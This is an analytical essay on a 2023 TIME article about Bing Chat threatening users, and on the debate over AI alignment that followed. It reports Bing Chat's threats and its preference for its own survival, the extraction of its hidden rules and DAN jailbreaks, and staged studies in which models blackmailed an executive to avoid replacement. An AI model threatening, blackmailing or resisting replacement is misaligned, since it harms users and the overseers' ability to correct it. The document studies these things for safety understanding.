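# Billy Perrigo's 2023 TIME article on Bing's threats to users

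## What the article said and whom it relied on

*The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* is a news article by Billy Perrigo, a correspondent at TIME magazine, published on 17 February 2023. Ten days earlier, Microsoft had added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its Bing search engine, and some early users had received messages that read as threats. Perrigo took those messages as evidence about the whole AI industry. His thesis is that AI companies cannot yet control the systems they build and are releasing them anyway because they are racing one another. He thought the same failure in a more capable system could be far more dangerous.

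### Background

The rush that Perrigo described began with ChatGPT, a chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released to the public for free in late November 2022. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported that analysts at the bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, two months after launch. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram two and a half years.

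Google responded on 6 February, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a chatbot named Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023). He opened it only to "trusted testers" and promised public access within weeks. The next day Microsoft (2023) launched the new Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model that the company described as more powerful than ChatGPT. This was a limited preview with a waiting list, which Microsoft planned to extend to millions of people in the coming weeks. So when Perrigo wrote, a fairly small group had used Bing Chat, and the general public could not yet try Bard.

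All three products run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model builds a reply piece by piece, each piece a plausible continuation of everything before it, and with enough training it can hold a conversation this way. Nobody writes the replies, or rules for producing them, in ordinary code. Bing Chat could also search the web, which ChatGPT could not do at the time. Text from the pages it found went into the model's input along with the user's question.

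Developers can steer such a model in several ways, including system prompts and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions, placed before the conversation, that tells the model how to behave. Bing Chat's instructions contained Microsoft's internal code name for it, Sydney, and users adopted that name for the personality they met. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and further training uses the ratings to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. Unlike a system prompt, RLHF changes the model itself.

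Perrigo compared RLHF to giving a dog a treat for sitting. The comparison is fair, but he also wrote that the method tries to reduce the "thought processes" behind bad outcomes, which is slightly inaccurate. Raters see only the model's answers, and training on their ratings changes what happens inside the model only indirectly.

Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system do what its designers and users intend. Perrigo wrote more broadly of "aligning" AI to human values. A chatbot could do exactly what its designers wanted and still serve bad values, if the designers had them. The difference hardly matters for Bing Chat, because threatening customers is a failure under both definitions.

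### The argument and the support for each step

Perrigo starts with the threats. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old German student who had published the chatbot's hidden rules, received a message calling him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", and Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded one in which the chatbot listed blackmail among the things it could do to him. Perrigo added two cases from other journalists. The chatbot declared its love to Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, and it told a reporter at The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams, though Perrigo noted that there was no evidence for the spying. He establishes that the chatbot produced these words, but does not suggest that it carried out any of the threats.

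Perrigo then turns to whether the people who made Bing intended any of this behavior. Connor Leahy, the head of an AI safety company and the article's main source, told him that they did not. Microsoft likewise wrote of "a style we didn't intend" in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post published two days before the article.

The article gives weaker support for the companion claim, that the makers barely understand their own systems. Perrigo writes that the computer scientists behind ChatGPT, Bing and Bard "know startlingly little about how they work", but he cites nobody for this. Later in the same paragraph, he says more cautiously that the models' unpredictable behaviour "may be a sign" that their creators have a hazy understanding of them.

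The careful version is easier to defend. Engineers could not trace how a model of this size arrived at a given sentence, and few researchers would have disputed that in 2023. But it does not follow that they had no idea why a chatbot might turn hostile. Microsoft offered two explanations in its post: that very long conversations can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes mirrors the tone in which people address it. Perrigo mentioned the long conversations and left out the mirroring. A reader of the article alone would therefore think the company had less of an explanation than it did. (Whether the explanation was a good one is another matter.)

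Leahy thinks training with RLHF puts a friendly mask on a system that stays alien underneath. In support, Perrigo reports that people had found many ways to "jailbreak" ChatGPT, or get around its safety features with specially written requests. One was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that could lead ChatGPT to produce violent or sexually explicit text against OpenAI's policies.

Jailbreaks show that the training failed to remove the unwanted behaviour, but not what lies underneath, alien or otherwise. Perrigo nonetheless adopts his source's metaphor in the next paragraph, writing in his own voice of unexpected prompts "stripping away the tiny mask".

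In his account of the race, Perrigo reports the launches by Microsoft and Google as facts. His own interpretation is that large companies were rushing out technologies they had until recently held back while they worked to make them safer. He also reports that "many in the field" worried that these companies were neglecting alignment research to keep releasing products.

The article's argument ends with a forecast. Leahy calls Sydney "a warning shot", meaning a limited failure that warns of a worse one, and expects that systems of this type will become "existentially dangerous", which in this field means dangerous to the survival of humanity. Perrigo attributes a more detailed version to unnamed experts, who fear that future systems could manipulate people into acting for them and could prevent anyone from switching them off. Nothing in Bing Chat's behaviour that week could confirm these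 predictions, and the article mostly makes clear that they are people's expectations. However, the line under the headline, "It's a sign of worse to come", states the prediction as fact and attributes it to no one.

### The sources

Most of the article's argument comes from Connor Leahy. From the point where he first appears, the article has nine more paragraphs, and seven of them, including the last, quote or paraphrase him. He was then chief executive of Conjecture, a London start-up. Sifted's *Connor Leahy*, a conference profile, describes Conjecture's work as understanding large machine-learning models and aligning them to human values. He had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that does open research on AI.

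Leahy knew language models well, which Perrigo could have mentioned, but the article gives only his post at Conjecture. He also ran a company founded to address the danger he was describing, and he was more alarmed than most AI researchers. His later career is consistent with that. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. None of this makes him wrong, but the article quotes him as an outside observer and gives no sign that he had inside knowledge of how Microsoft or OpenAI had built Bing Chat.

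Perrigo names no AI researcher besides Leahy. He writes "experts say" when he claims that a chatbot with web access carries added risks, but then quotes only Leahy. He also uses "experts fear" and "many in the field" without naming anyone. The plural is probably accurate, since others certainly shared Leahy's worries in early 2023. But a reader cannot tell how many experts Perrigo had in mind or how typical they were, and he quotes nobody who found the same messages less alarming.

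Von Hagen is the other person Perrigo interviewed. He is a good witness to what happened to him, but his wider remarks, such as his hope that the episode would make people take AI risk seriously, are the views of a technically minded student. The article includes no interview with Lazar. Perrigo relied instead on the screen recording that Lazar (2023) had posted on Twitter, where Lazar had also begun to set out his own thoughts about ChatGPT. The lack of an interview is a small loss, because Lazar is a philosopher and might have had something to say about what the chatbot's threat against him meant.

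Microsoft's side comes entirely from the blog post. Perrigo wrote that the company "admitted" Bing was prone to "being derailed", but "being derailed" is his phrase. Microsoft wrote, more mildly, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or out of keeping with its designed tone. It added that most users would not run into this and that 71 per cent of the ratings on the new Bing's answers were positive. It did not mention threats. Because Perrigo's sentence directly follows his account of the threats, readers could easily mistake it for Microsoft's acknowledgement of them. He quotes no spokesperson for Microsoft or OpenAI, and does not mention having asked either for comment.

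Perrigo qualifies his warning in places. Von Hagen told him that he felt in no present danger from Bing Chat because its abilities were limited, and Perrigo adds that it was no Skynet, the murderous computer system of the *Terminator* films. Leahy also saw no reason to head for the nearest bunker immediately. Read fairly, the article presents Bing Chat as a danger mainly because of what it indicated about its successors.

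Near the first of these concessions, Perrigo does overstate what the chatbot could do, crediting it with an "unprecedented" ability to update its understanding of the world in real time. Bing Chat could look things up, and the results became part of the text it was responding to, but the model did not learn from them in any lasting way.

### Perrigo's other reporting

The article was Perrigo's third substantial piece on this subject in about a month, and it links to the other two. The earliest, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), was published on 18 January and found that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages of text, many describing sexual abuse and violence, to the outsourcing firm Sama. About three dozen workers in Kenya read and labelled them for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI was to pay Sama $12.50 an hour under their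 contracts. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally.

In the Bing article, Perrigo links to this investigation just before complaining that RLHF relies on exploitative labour. The investigation doesn't quite support that. The Kenyan workers' labels went into a tool that detects toxic text, which OpenAI built into ChatGPT, and into efforts to remove such text from training data. Both are safety measures, but neither is RLHF, in which people rate the model's own answers. The objection to the working conditions stands whatever the labels were for.

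Perrigo also worked quite differently on the two pieces. For the Kenyan story, he reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and printed the companies' answers where they disputed a point. For instance, three workers put the expected load at 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama put it at 70. The Bing article has nothing comparable. It is a quick piece about events of the same week, and it relies mainly on two interviews and on material that other people had already made public.

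The second linked piece was TIME's cover story on the AI arms race, which Perrigo and his colleague Andrew R. Chow published the day before the Bing article. Chow and Perrigo (2023), in *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything*, a newsletter introducing the story, said that they had spent months interviewing people at every level of the industry, from data labellers in Kenya to chief executives. They argued that readers should be at least as concerned as excited. Perrigo put the central claim more bluntly in a tweet that the newsletter Everyday AI reproduced, saying that the race had led the big companies to release AI systems they had once held back, even though the systems were no safer than before. The Bing article links to the cover story twice and repeats this claim without further argument, using Bing Chat as the example.

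Before writing about AI, Perrigo reported on social media companies and the people who work for them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* credits his earlier investigation of Facebook's content moderators in Africa with leading to a lawsuit in Kenya and a successful vote to unionise. He has since written often about AI policy and security. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence* page for May 2023 includes his coverage of planned AI rules and the warm reception US senators gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His later TIME articles include pieces on how tariffs affect AI development and the vulnerability of AI data centres to Chinese espionage.

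## Why Bing Chat threatened users and why it was released in that state

### Von Hagen's exchange

On 9 February 2023, two days after the launch, Marvin von Hagen posted Bing Chat's hidden instructions on Twitter. Other users had got the chatbot to reveal much the same text using different methods, and Microsoft soon confirmed that it was genuine. Five days after his post, von Hagen asked the chatbot about himself.

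TIME reports only that von Hagen asked the chatbot what it knew about him. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Bing* (2023), printed a full version of the question. In it, von Hagen also asked for the chatbot's honest opinion of him and whether it was more important to protect its rules from him or to avoid harming him.

Bing Chat first ran web searches for "Marvin von Hagen" and "Bing Chat" and added the results to the model's input. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a description of the system last updated in April of that year, lists the rest of the input as the user's message, the recent conversation and the system prompt. So the model was continuing a text that contained confidential rules, search results about a student who had published them, and a message from the student asking whether Bing Chat would harm him to protect the rules.

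Bing Chat's reply identified von Hagen as a student in Munich with 503 Twitter followers who had tweeted about its rules. It described him as curious and intelligent but also "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you", and said it would not harm him "unless you harm me first". It also said it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. The message ended with thanks for using Bing Chat and a smiley face.

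Much of the chatbot's reply to von Hagen comes directly from its hidden rules. The rules required it to refuse requests to reveal or change them because they were "confidential and permanent", a phrase the reply repeats. When a user asked for harmful content, the chatbot had to add a disclaimer, summarise search results in a harmless way, or do a similar but harmless task. The reply lists the same options for what the chatbot would do if von Hagen harmed it or asked for something harmful. Read literally, this part of the threat meant that it might answer him with a disclaimer. Nothing in the published rules resembles the threat to call the authorities.

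The reply that Perrigo quoted in TIME is worded slightly differently ("integrity and confidentiality"), so it must come from another attempt. There was at least one more attempt. Tangermann, in *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, describes an exchange that von Hagen captured on video, in which he asked whether his survival mattered more than the chatbot's and it answered that it "would probably choose my own". When von Hagen (2023) tweeted about these replies, he combined lines from several of them, which makes them look like a single long reply.

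Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, ran something close to a control experiment on how much the question mattered. He asked Bing Chat what it knew about von Hagen, without giving it a choice between rules and harm. It found the tweet about its rules, wrote that this did not bother it, and called von Hagen "friendly and intelligent". It wrote about revenge only after Thompson told it to pretend that its rules did not apply. This was a single conversation, and the same model can answer the same question differently on another day, but it suggests that finding the tweets was not enough to produce a threat.

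A reporter for Tom's Hardware did have a hostile conversation with the chatbot in which it named von Hagen and Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who had also exposed the rules. But the reporter had asked the chatbot who had harmed it, so most of the story again came from the user's question.

### Lazar's exchange and the deleted messages

The message to the philosopher Seth Lazar was much blunter. It began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" and added that the chatbot could expose and ruin him. Lazar posted a recording on Twitter that shows the threat appearing and then vanishing a moment later. He also posted a second exchange in which, by his description, the chatbot threatened to kill him for exposing its plans to Kevin Roose. Perrigo does not report what Lazar had typed beforehand, so readers cannot judge from his article how far Lazar had led the chatbot towards the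 threat.

Both Lazar and Perrigo wrote that the chatbot deleted its own message, but it is more likely that a separate filter removed it. According to Microsoft's April description, Bing used classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, to check both users' messages and generated replies. If a classifier flagged a reply, the system could withhold it, change the subject, or send the user to ordinary search results.

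Other users saw the same thing. Dorf on Law's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal* (2023) quotes Roose's transcript, which describes a list of destructive fantasies being replaced by an apology for not knowing enough about the topic. Thompson saw a multi-paragraph answer about taking revenge on von Hagen disappear before he could take a screenshot.

Bing Chat displayed its replies while the model was still writing them, so the filter checked text that the user could already read. It could cut a bad answer short and replace it, but Lazar had already seen the reply it removed. The filter also did not change the model, which was just as likely to write something similar the next time. Microsoft could have held each reply back until the filter had checked all of it, but users would have waited longer for every answer. A filter also misses whatever its categories do not cover, which may be why the politely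 worded reply to von Hagen stayed on the screen while the reply to Lazar disappeared.

### How good the evidence is

Anyone can fake a screenshot, and the *Washington Post* warned that it could not independently verify some of those in circulation. *The Day*, a local newspaper, carried the *Post*'s report as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. Willison briefly wondered whether the strangest screenshots were a prank, but decided they were probably real because they matched what other people were seeing.

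The recordings are better evidence, and several journalists met the same hostility. After a reader reported that Bing Chat became abusive when given an Ars Technica article about its weaknesses, Ars Technica tried this and got the same result. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that Bing Chat complained to Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press technology reporter, about past news coverage, insulted his appearance and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Futurism's *AskBing for a Friend* quotes a similar tirade that calls a journalist "the culprit and the enemy".

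There is little doubt that Bing Chat produced messages of this kind, and there is good evidence that they were fairly easy to find, but the evidence does not show how often ordinary users encountered them. Reproducing a particular message was harder. Thompson found that other people's prompts never seemed to work for him, and he suspected that Microsoft was updating the chatbot in the meantime.

In many of these cases, the conversation had turned to Bing Chat itself and to people who had exposed or criticised it. Any explanation of the threats should account for that.

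### Explanations for the threats

Microsoft mainly blamed sessions of 15 or more questions, but von Hagen's exchange was almost certainly shorter. The reply that Willison printed opens with "Hello, this is Bing", which the hidden rules allowed only at the beginning of a conversation. The reply therefore looks like an answer to von Hagen's first message, though this isn't proof, because the chatbot did not always follow its rules.

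Willison suggested that long sessions could cause the problem because the original rules might drop out of the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. This could partly explain what happened to Roose and Thompson, who each talked to the chatbot for about two hours, but it cannot explain a reply that recites the rules nearly word for word. Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw told the *Post* that 90 per cent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, but that is little reassurance if the problem can appear after the first message.

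Microsoft's other explanation was that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Von Hagen's question began with "Hey!" and was civil. A Reddit user who tried to convince the chatbot that the year was 2023 was also civil, and was told "You have not been a good user". If "tone" means rudeness, the explanation fails in both cases. It fits better if the model was picking up the user's premises, since von Hagen's question assumed a conflict between him and the rules, and the reply accepted that assumption. But Microsoft also said that this scenario "requires a lot of prompting", and von Hagen seems to have needed only one question.

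Another explanation is that the model was imitating its training text. Under von Hagen's forum post, *Sydney (aka Bing) found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*, one commenter argued that the model had matched his question to science fiction stories about humans fighting machines and continued in the same style. Thompson instead pictured an overachiever who feels unappreciated and constantly takes offence, a type common on the internet. Boing Boing's *Bing* (2023) explains more simply that people get upset in writing when someone challenges their dignity, and that the model had learned from their writing.

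The story account fits the pattern in the cases well. Most readers could guess how a story continues when a machine with secret rules meets the man who exposed them. But ChatGPT had also learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and it had produced nothing like the same run of threats in more than two months of public use. The story account therefore explains why the threats took the form they did, but some difference between the two systems is needed to explain why they came from Bing Chat and not from ChatGPT.

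Unlike ChatGPT, Bing Chat could search the web and find what people were writing about it. It may also have been trained differently. Willison noticed that Microsoft had given the chatbot a long list of written rules, and he wondered whether the company had relied on these instead of the RLHF that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. The essayist Gwern Branwen guessed that Bing Chat ran on an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned (trained further) on sample dialogues, without RLHF.

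Microsoft has confirmed the first part of that guess, that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, the model OpenAI released publicly in March 2023. The rest has some support too. Mikhail Parakhin, an executive on the Bing team, wrote that the chatbot had originally used a different model and that Microsoft had moved to OpenAI's best one by "gradual iterations". The company was therefore not starting from ChatGPT. Later in 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre answers.

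That report is good evidence that the training was insufficient by OpenAI's standards. Some people also took it as proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, but a model that has had a little RLHF can still need more training. Neither company has published a full account of how they trained the version released in February.

The most plausible explanation combines several of these. The user's question and the search results set up a quarrel over the secret rules, and the model had learned from its training text how such quarrels go. Bing Chat's further training did not keep it in the role of a patient assistant, as ChatGPT's probably would have. People who had never spoken to each other met the same touchy, emoji-heavy personality, and nobody has shown which part of the training made it so consistent.

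### The fixes

Microsoft restricted the chatbot on 17 February, the day TIME published Perrigo's article. Willison recorded new limits of five exchanges per conversation and 50 messages a day. The chatbot also began politely refusing to continue when users asked about Bing Chat itself or its feelings.

Microsoft based the turn limit on its theory about long sessions, and the limit would have cut off Roose and Thompson early. It would not have stopped Bing from answering von Hagen's opening question, but Bing's refusal to discuss itself probably would have, since that subject set off so many of the hostile replies.

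Users complained that the chatbot had become useless, and Microsoft soon raised the limit to six exchanges and eventually to 30. It also let people choose between precise, balanced and creative styles. Some users could still bring Sydney back with specially written prompts, and a year later similar prompts led the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, to threaten people again. This suggests that the model could still produce hostile replies, and that the restrictions mostly kept users away from the conditions that led to them.

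### Competition and the early release

Perrigo's claim that companies were racing is well supported. Around the launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he hoped Google would show that it could dance. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he added. In April 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, had written in an internal email that it was a fatal error at such a moment to worry about things the company could fix later. The email is stronger evidence than Nadella's remark because Schillace was writing for colleagues, while Nadella was performing for an audience. As quoted, though, Schillace was discussing strategy in general, not the decision to release Bing Chat.

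Some experts thought at the time that Microsoft had released Bing Chat too soon. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the *Post* that it was "irresponsible for Microsoft to have released it this quickly", and that releasing it to everyone without fixes would be far worse.

By its own account, Microsoft began preparing in the late summer of 2022, when it started exploring GPT-4, and its staff worked with OpenAI on red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. It then released Bing Chat through a waiting list so that it could find problems before everyone had access. That same week, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said of AI models in general that "You have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what they can do.

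But in this case a user had already discovered the problem. On 23 November 2022, someone in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about a chatbot called "Sidney". Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, points out that this was a week before the release of ChatGPT. When the user threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and added the line that Mollman (2023) used as his headline, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*.

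This complaint supports one half of the article's argument and weakens the other. Microsoft had a written report of the hostility, on a public site it ran, about eleven weeks before the launch. But Perrigo dates the rush to market from ChatGPT's success, and the hostility appeared before ChatGPT came out. The race he described therefore cannot have caused the hostility, although it may have discouraged Microsoft from stopping to fix it.

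It isn't clear that anyone responsible for the launch had read the complaint. Parakhin said that Sydney had run in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and that his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual responsible-AI issues. The forum post shows that he was wrong about the feedback. If he was honestly describing what he knew, Microsoft missed the warning rather than ignoring it. According to the April document, Microsoft learned during the preview that very long sessions could push the chatbot away from its intended tone, which also suggests that it had missed the warning.

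More about the Indian tests came out in March 2025, when the *Wall Street Journal* published an extract from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI. According to Windows Central's summary, Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board, and an independent member of OpenAI's own board of directors learned of this from an employee after a board meeting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary, adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had failed to tell the directors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, identifies the chatbot in that test as Sydney. However, the user who complained in November may not have been talking to GPT-4, because Microsoft had also used the name Sydney for other models.

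The tests came up again in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the Indian deployment was one of the warning signs that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023. Tasha McCauley, then a director, testified that the board had worried he was not forthcoming enough. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards making money, so the verdict does not settle what happened in India.

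*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that at the same trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, accused Altman of falsely telling her that lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which is later than the one used in Bing, so the accusation does not appear to be about Bing.

Skipping a safety review is evidence of carelessness, but it does not show that a review would have caught the hostility. In its April document, Microsoft gives examples of the content it was trying to prevent, such as hate speech, violence, self-harm and false information. The examples do not include a chatbot taking offence at its users. If the reviewers had the same list in mind, they might have missed the problem even with another few months of checking.

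The best evidence that haste contributed to the threats is OpenAI's reported warning. If the *Journal* was right, Microsoft knew that the model needed more training to reduce bizarre answers and launched without it. More training would probably have helped, given how differently ChatGPT behaved. But the *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, and the warning it reported was about strange answers in general and did not mention threats. In February, Microsoft took only ten days from the launch to introduce restrictions that made hostile replies much rarer, so a fairly short delay could have spared many early users if someone had known to look for the problem.

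## Whether the threats showed an unsolved alignment problem

### Leahy's argument

Nobody seriously disputed that Bing Chat had done things its makers did not want. People disagreed about whether the threats were an early case of the problem alignment researchers fear or just the result of a bad product launch. Perrigo thought they were an early case, and Connor Leahy supplied most of the reasoning. Pieced together from his quotations in TIME, the argument goes roughly like this:

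1. A language model works in ways that are alien to people, and RLHF does not change that. It only adds "a nice little mask".
2. An unexpected prompt can knock the mask off and expose what is underneath.
3. Models are becoming more powerful without becoming any less alien.
4. Later systems of this type will therefore become dangerous, eventually to humanity as a whole.

The mask metaphor implies that a model works very differently from a human mind and that its good behaviour is superficial. An example in Lambert's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lends some support to both ideas. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that had only learned to continue text, was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then rambled about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained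 version of the same model, answered in two neat sentences. Lambert describes the stage of training that includes RLHF as largely a matter of style.

That is fairly close to Leahy's description, except that without the mask, the raw model's answer reads like fragments of an almanac rather than anything sinister.

Leahy was not quite consistent about whether the underlying system has motives. He told Perrigo that good and evil "don't really make sense" as descriptions of something so alien, but he also spoke of its "inscrutable motives" and said that we don't know what these systems want. The article goes on to describe the dangers of AI manipulating people and avoiding being switched off. A system without motives would have no reason of its own to do either, though it could still be dangerous, as a badly understood chemical plant can.

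Bing Chat is also an awkward example of a mask slipping, because it may never have had much of a mask. Many people suspected that Microsoft gave it little or no RLHF. ChatGPT's jailbreaks are better evidence for the second step, because OpenAI certainly used RLHF on ChatGPT. Von Hagen's question to Bing was civil and not especially strange, and Sydney's touchy but consistent personality doesn't much resemble the "underbelly of insanity" that Leahy described.

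### What counts as misalignment

Several people who knew the field judged Bing Chat in early 2023, though not in response to Perrigo's article.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* two days before the TIME article. He collected examples of the chatbot's hostility and wrote that he was surprised at how bad its further training seemed. He also offered a "scary hypothesis" that Bing Chat might run on a larger model than ChatGPT, and that failures like these might be harder to remove from more capable models. If true, this would supply the third step of Leahy's argument. As evidence, Hubinger cited an earlier paper he had worked on, which tested what models say about topics such as their own survival. This evidence was suggestive, but a model's answers to questions are a weak guide to what it would do.

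A commenter objected that a model can write "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without planning anything, since its words need not describe what is happening inside it. Hubinger explained that he had simply considered whether the chatbot behaved as Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. Other commenters added that the difference between planning and pretending matters less once someone connects a model to other software, because a program that carries out any plan the model writes will carry out a pretended one too.

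Benjamin Hilton applied a stricter test in *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He agreed that Bing Chat did things its designers did not want, but he was worried about systems that have goals and make plans to achieve them. This was because of instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and seek power. Hilton thought Bing Chat probably had no such goals and had simply learned its job badly. For instance, it had learned to end messages with a friendly emoji, and did so even when it was threatening someone. He compared the launch to that of *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a video game famous for its bugs.

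In a footnote, Hilton wrote that he was not sure what having a goal means, so he could not be sure whether Bing Chat had any. He took this vagueness as a reason to doubt the instrumental convergence argument as well, but it also makes his own verdict less secure.

In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked whether the threats were the first signs of the risks he had been writing about, and answered "yes and no". He had no access to the chatbot and no inside information. His best guess was that it was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, and that more of the training ChatGPT had received might easily fix the problem. He was disturbed that companies were spending huge sums on systems and then guessing, like everybody else, why they turned out polite or hostile. He expected Microsoft to make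 the chatbot behave better soon, but warned that this could be false reassurance.

Karnofsky's argument is better than Leahy's, mainly because it assumes less. It relies only on the fact that Bing Chat's makers could not predict how it would behave, and does not require that anything alien or hostile was hidden in it.

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, blamed a more ordinary failure, the removal of ChatGPT's guardrails. He said OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic answers, so it was "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed those protections. But Microsoft had not started from ChatGPT, so it probably never had them to remove. Narayanan also called it disingenuous of Microsoft to treat the failures as a question of tone, when the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

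Seth Lazar, who had received the bluntest threats, wrote on Twitter that the risk "isn't runaway AI" but a tool for manipulating people very effectively and at mass scale. Such a tool could be perfectly aligned with whoever was using it. The threats are weak evidence of that risk, though. Nobody was using Bing Chat to manipulate Lazar, and the threats were not effective manipulation, since the chatbot openly said it could blackmail him and a filter then removed the message.

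Much of this disagreement is about what "alignment" means. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI 2026) uses the ordinary definition, acting as intended, which does not mention goals. Bing Chat was misaligned by that definition, and Hilton would have to agree, since he accepted that the designers had not wanted the threats. If misalignment requires a system to pursue its own goals, Bing Chat probably was not misaligned, and Hubinger's examples do not prove that it was.

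But some of the disagreement is about facts. Karnofsky and Narayanan thought that known methods would probably fix this sort of behaviour, while Leahy and Hubinger suspected that it would persist or get worse as models improved. The evidence from research since 2023 is mixed.

### Characters inside the model

Story-acting was hard to test in 2023 because researchers had few ways to look inside a model and see what kind of character it was playing. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues working with Anthropic, introduced one. In this method, which Lambert covers in his textbook, researchers prompt a model to display a trait, such as malice, and then its opposite. They average the model's internal activity in each case and subtract one average from the other. The result, called a persona vector, is a direction in that activity that corresponds to the trait.

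Adding the vector while the model writes makes it more malicious, and subtracting it makes it less so. Researchers can also measure how far the model's activity points that way before it starts to answer. Chen and colleagues tested this on two fairly small open models, using vectors for malice, flattery and making things up. When they trained the models further on various kinds of data, shifts along each vector correlated strongly with changes in the matching behaviour (0.76 to 0.97).

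This supports the story-acting picture more than the mask picture. Researchers can locate a model's character inside the model and change it there, and further training can change it too, so training does more than cover up something fixed underneath. However, the method finds only traits that researchers think to look for. Microsoft also never released the model behind Bing Chat, so outsiders could not check whether Sydney's touchiness corresponded to a direction of this kind.

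Owain Evans's talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) presents related evidence. Evans and his colleagues trained models on examples of insecure computer code, and the models began to express sympathy for Nazism and other extreme views, though the code examples contained no such views. One natural explanation is that the models had learned to play the sort of character who would write harmful code, and adopted that character's other opinions too. The effect also appeared in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences, so it doesn't depend on undoing that training.

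In a podcast episode that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarised, Evans guessed that most sophisticated behaviour in models comes from personas. He doubted that a wholly alien agent lies underneath, which people in the field call the "shoggoth", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. He made a partial exception for reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task properly, because this may reflect some drive that is not fully part of the friendly persona.

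Evans's work also contains the best evidence for Leahy's second step. He tried several common remedies, such as mixing good data into the bad, and the models then looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests. The bad behaviour often came back when a prompt resembled the training data that had caused it. In one experiment, a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes generally behaved well but still gave misaligned responses to some prompts. So good behaviour can be superficial, and the right input can get past it, as Leahy said. But the researchers had put the hidden behaviour there themselves, and it was not especially alien.

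### Blackmail in staged scenarios

Bing Chat told Lazar that it could blackmail him, but it had no means of doing so. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues including Hubinger, tested what models would do if they had the means. In the best-known scenario, a model with an assigned goal managed email for a fictional company. It read messages revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal.

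The researchers tested versions of this scenario on 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive 96 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 80 per cent of the time. The executive and the company were fictional.

These rates are high partly because the researchers built the scenario to produce them. They closed off the easier ways for the model to protect its goal and placed the compromising email where the model could hardly miss it. A language model trained on thrillers would presumably recognize that the email could be used for blackmail. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and said they knew of no such case in real use. The figures therefore show that models could choose blackmail, but they are weak evidence of how often one would do so in an office.

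Staged scenarios do not always produce bad behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed instances.

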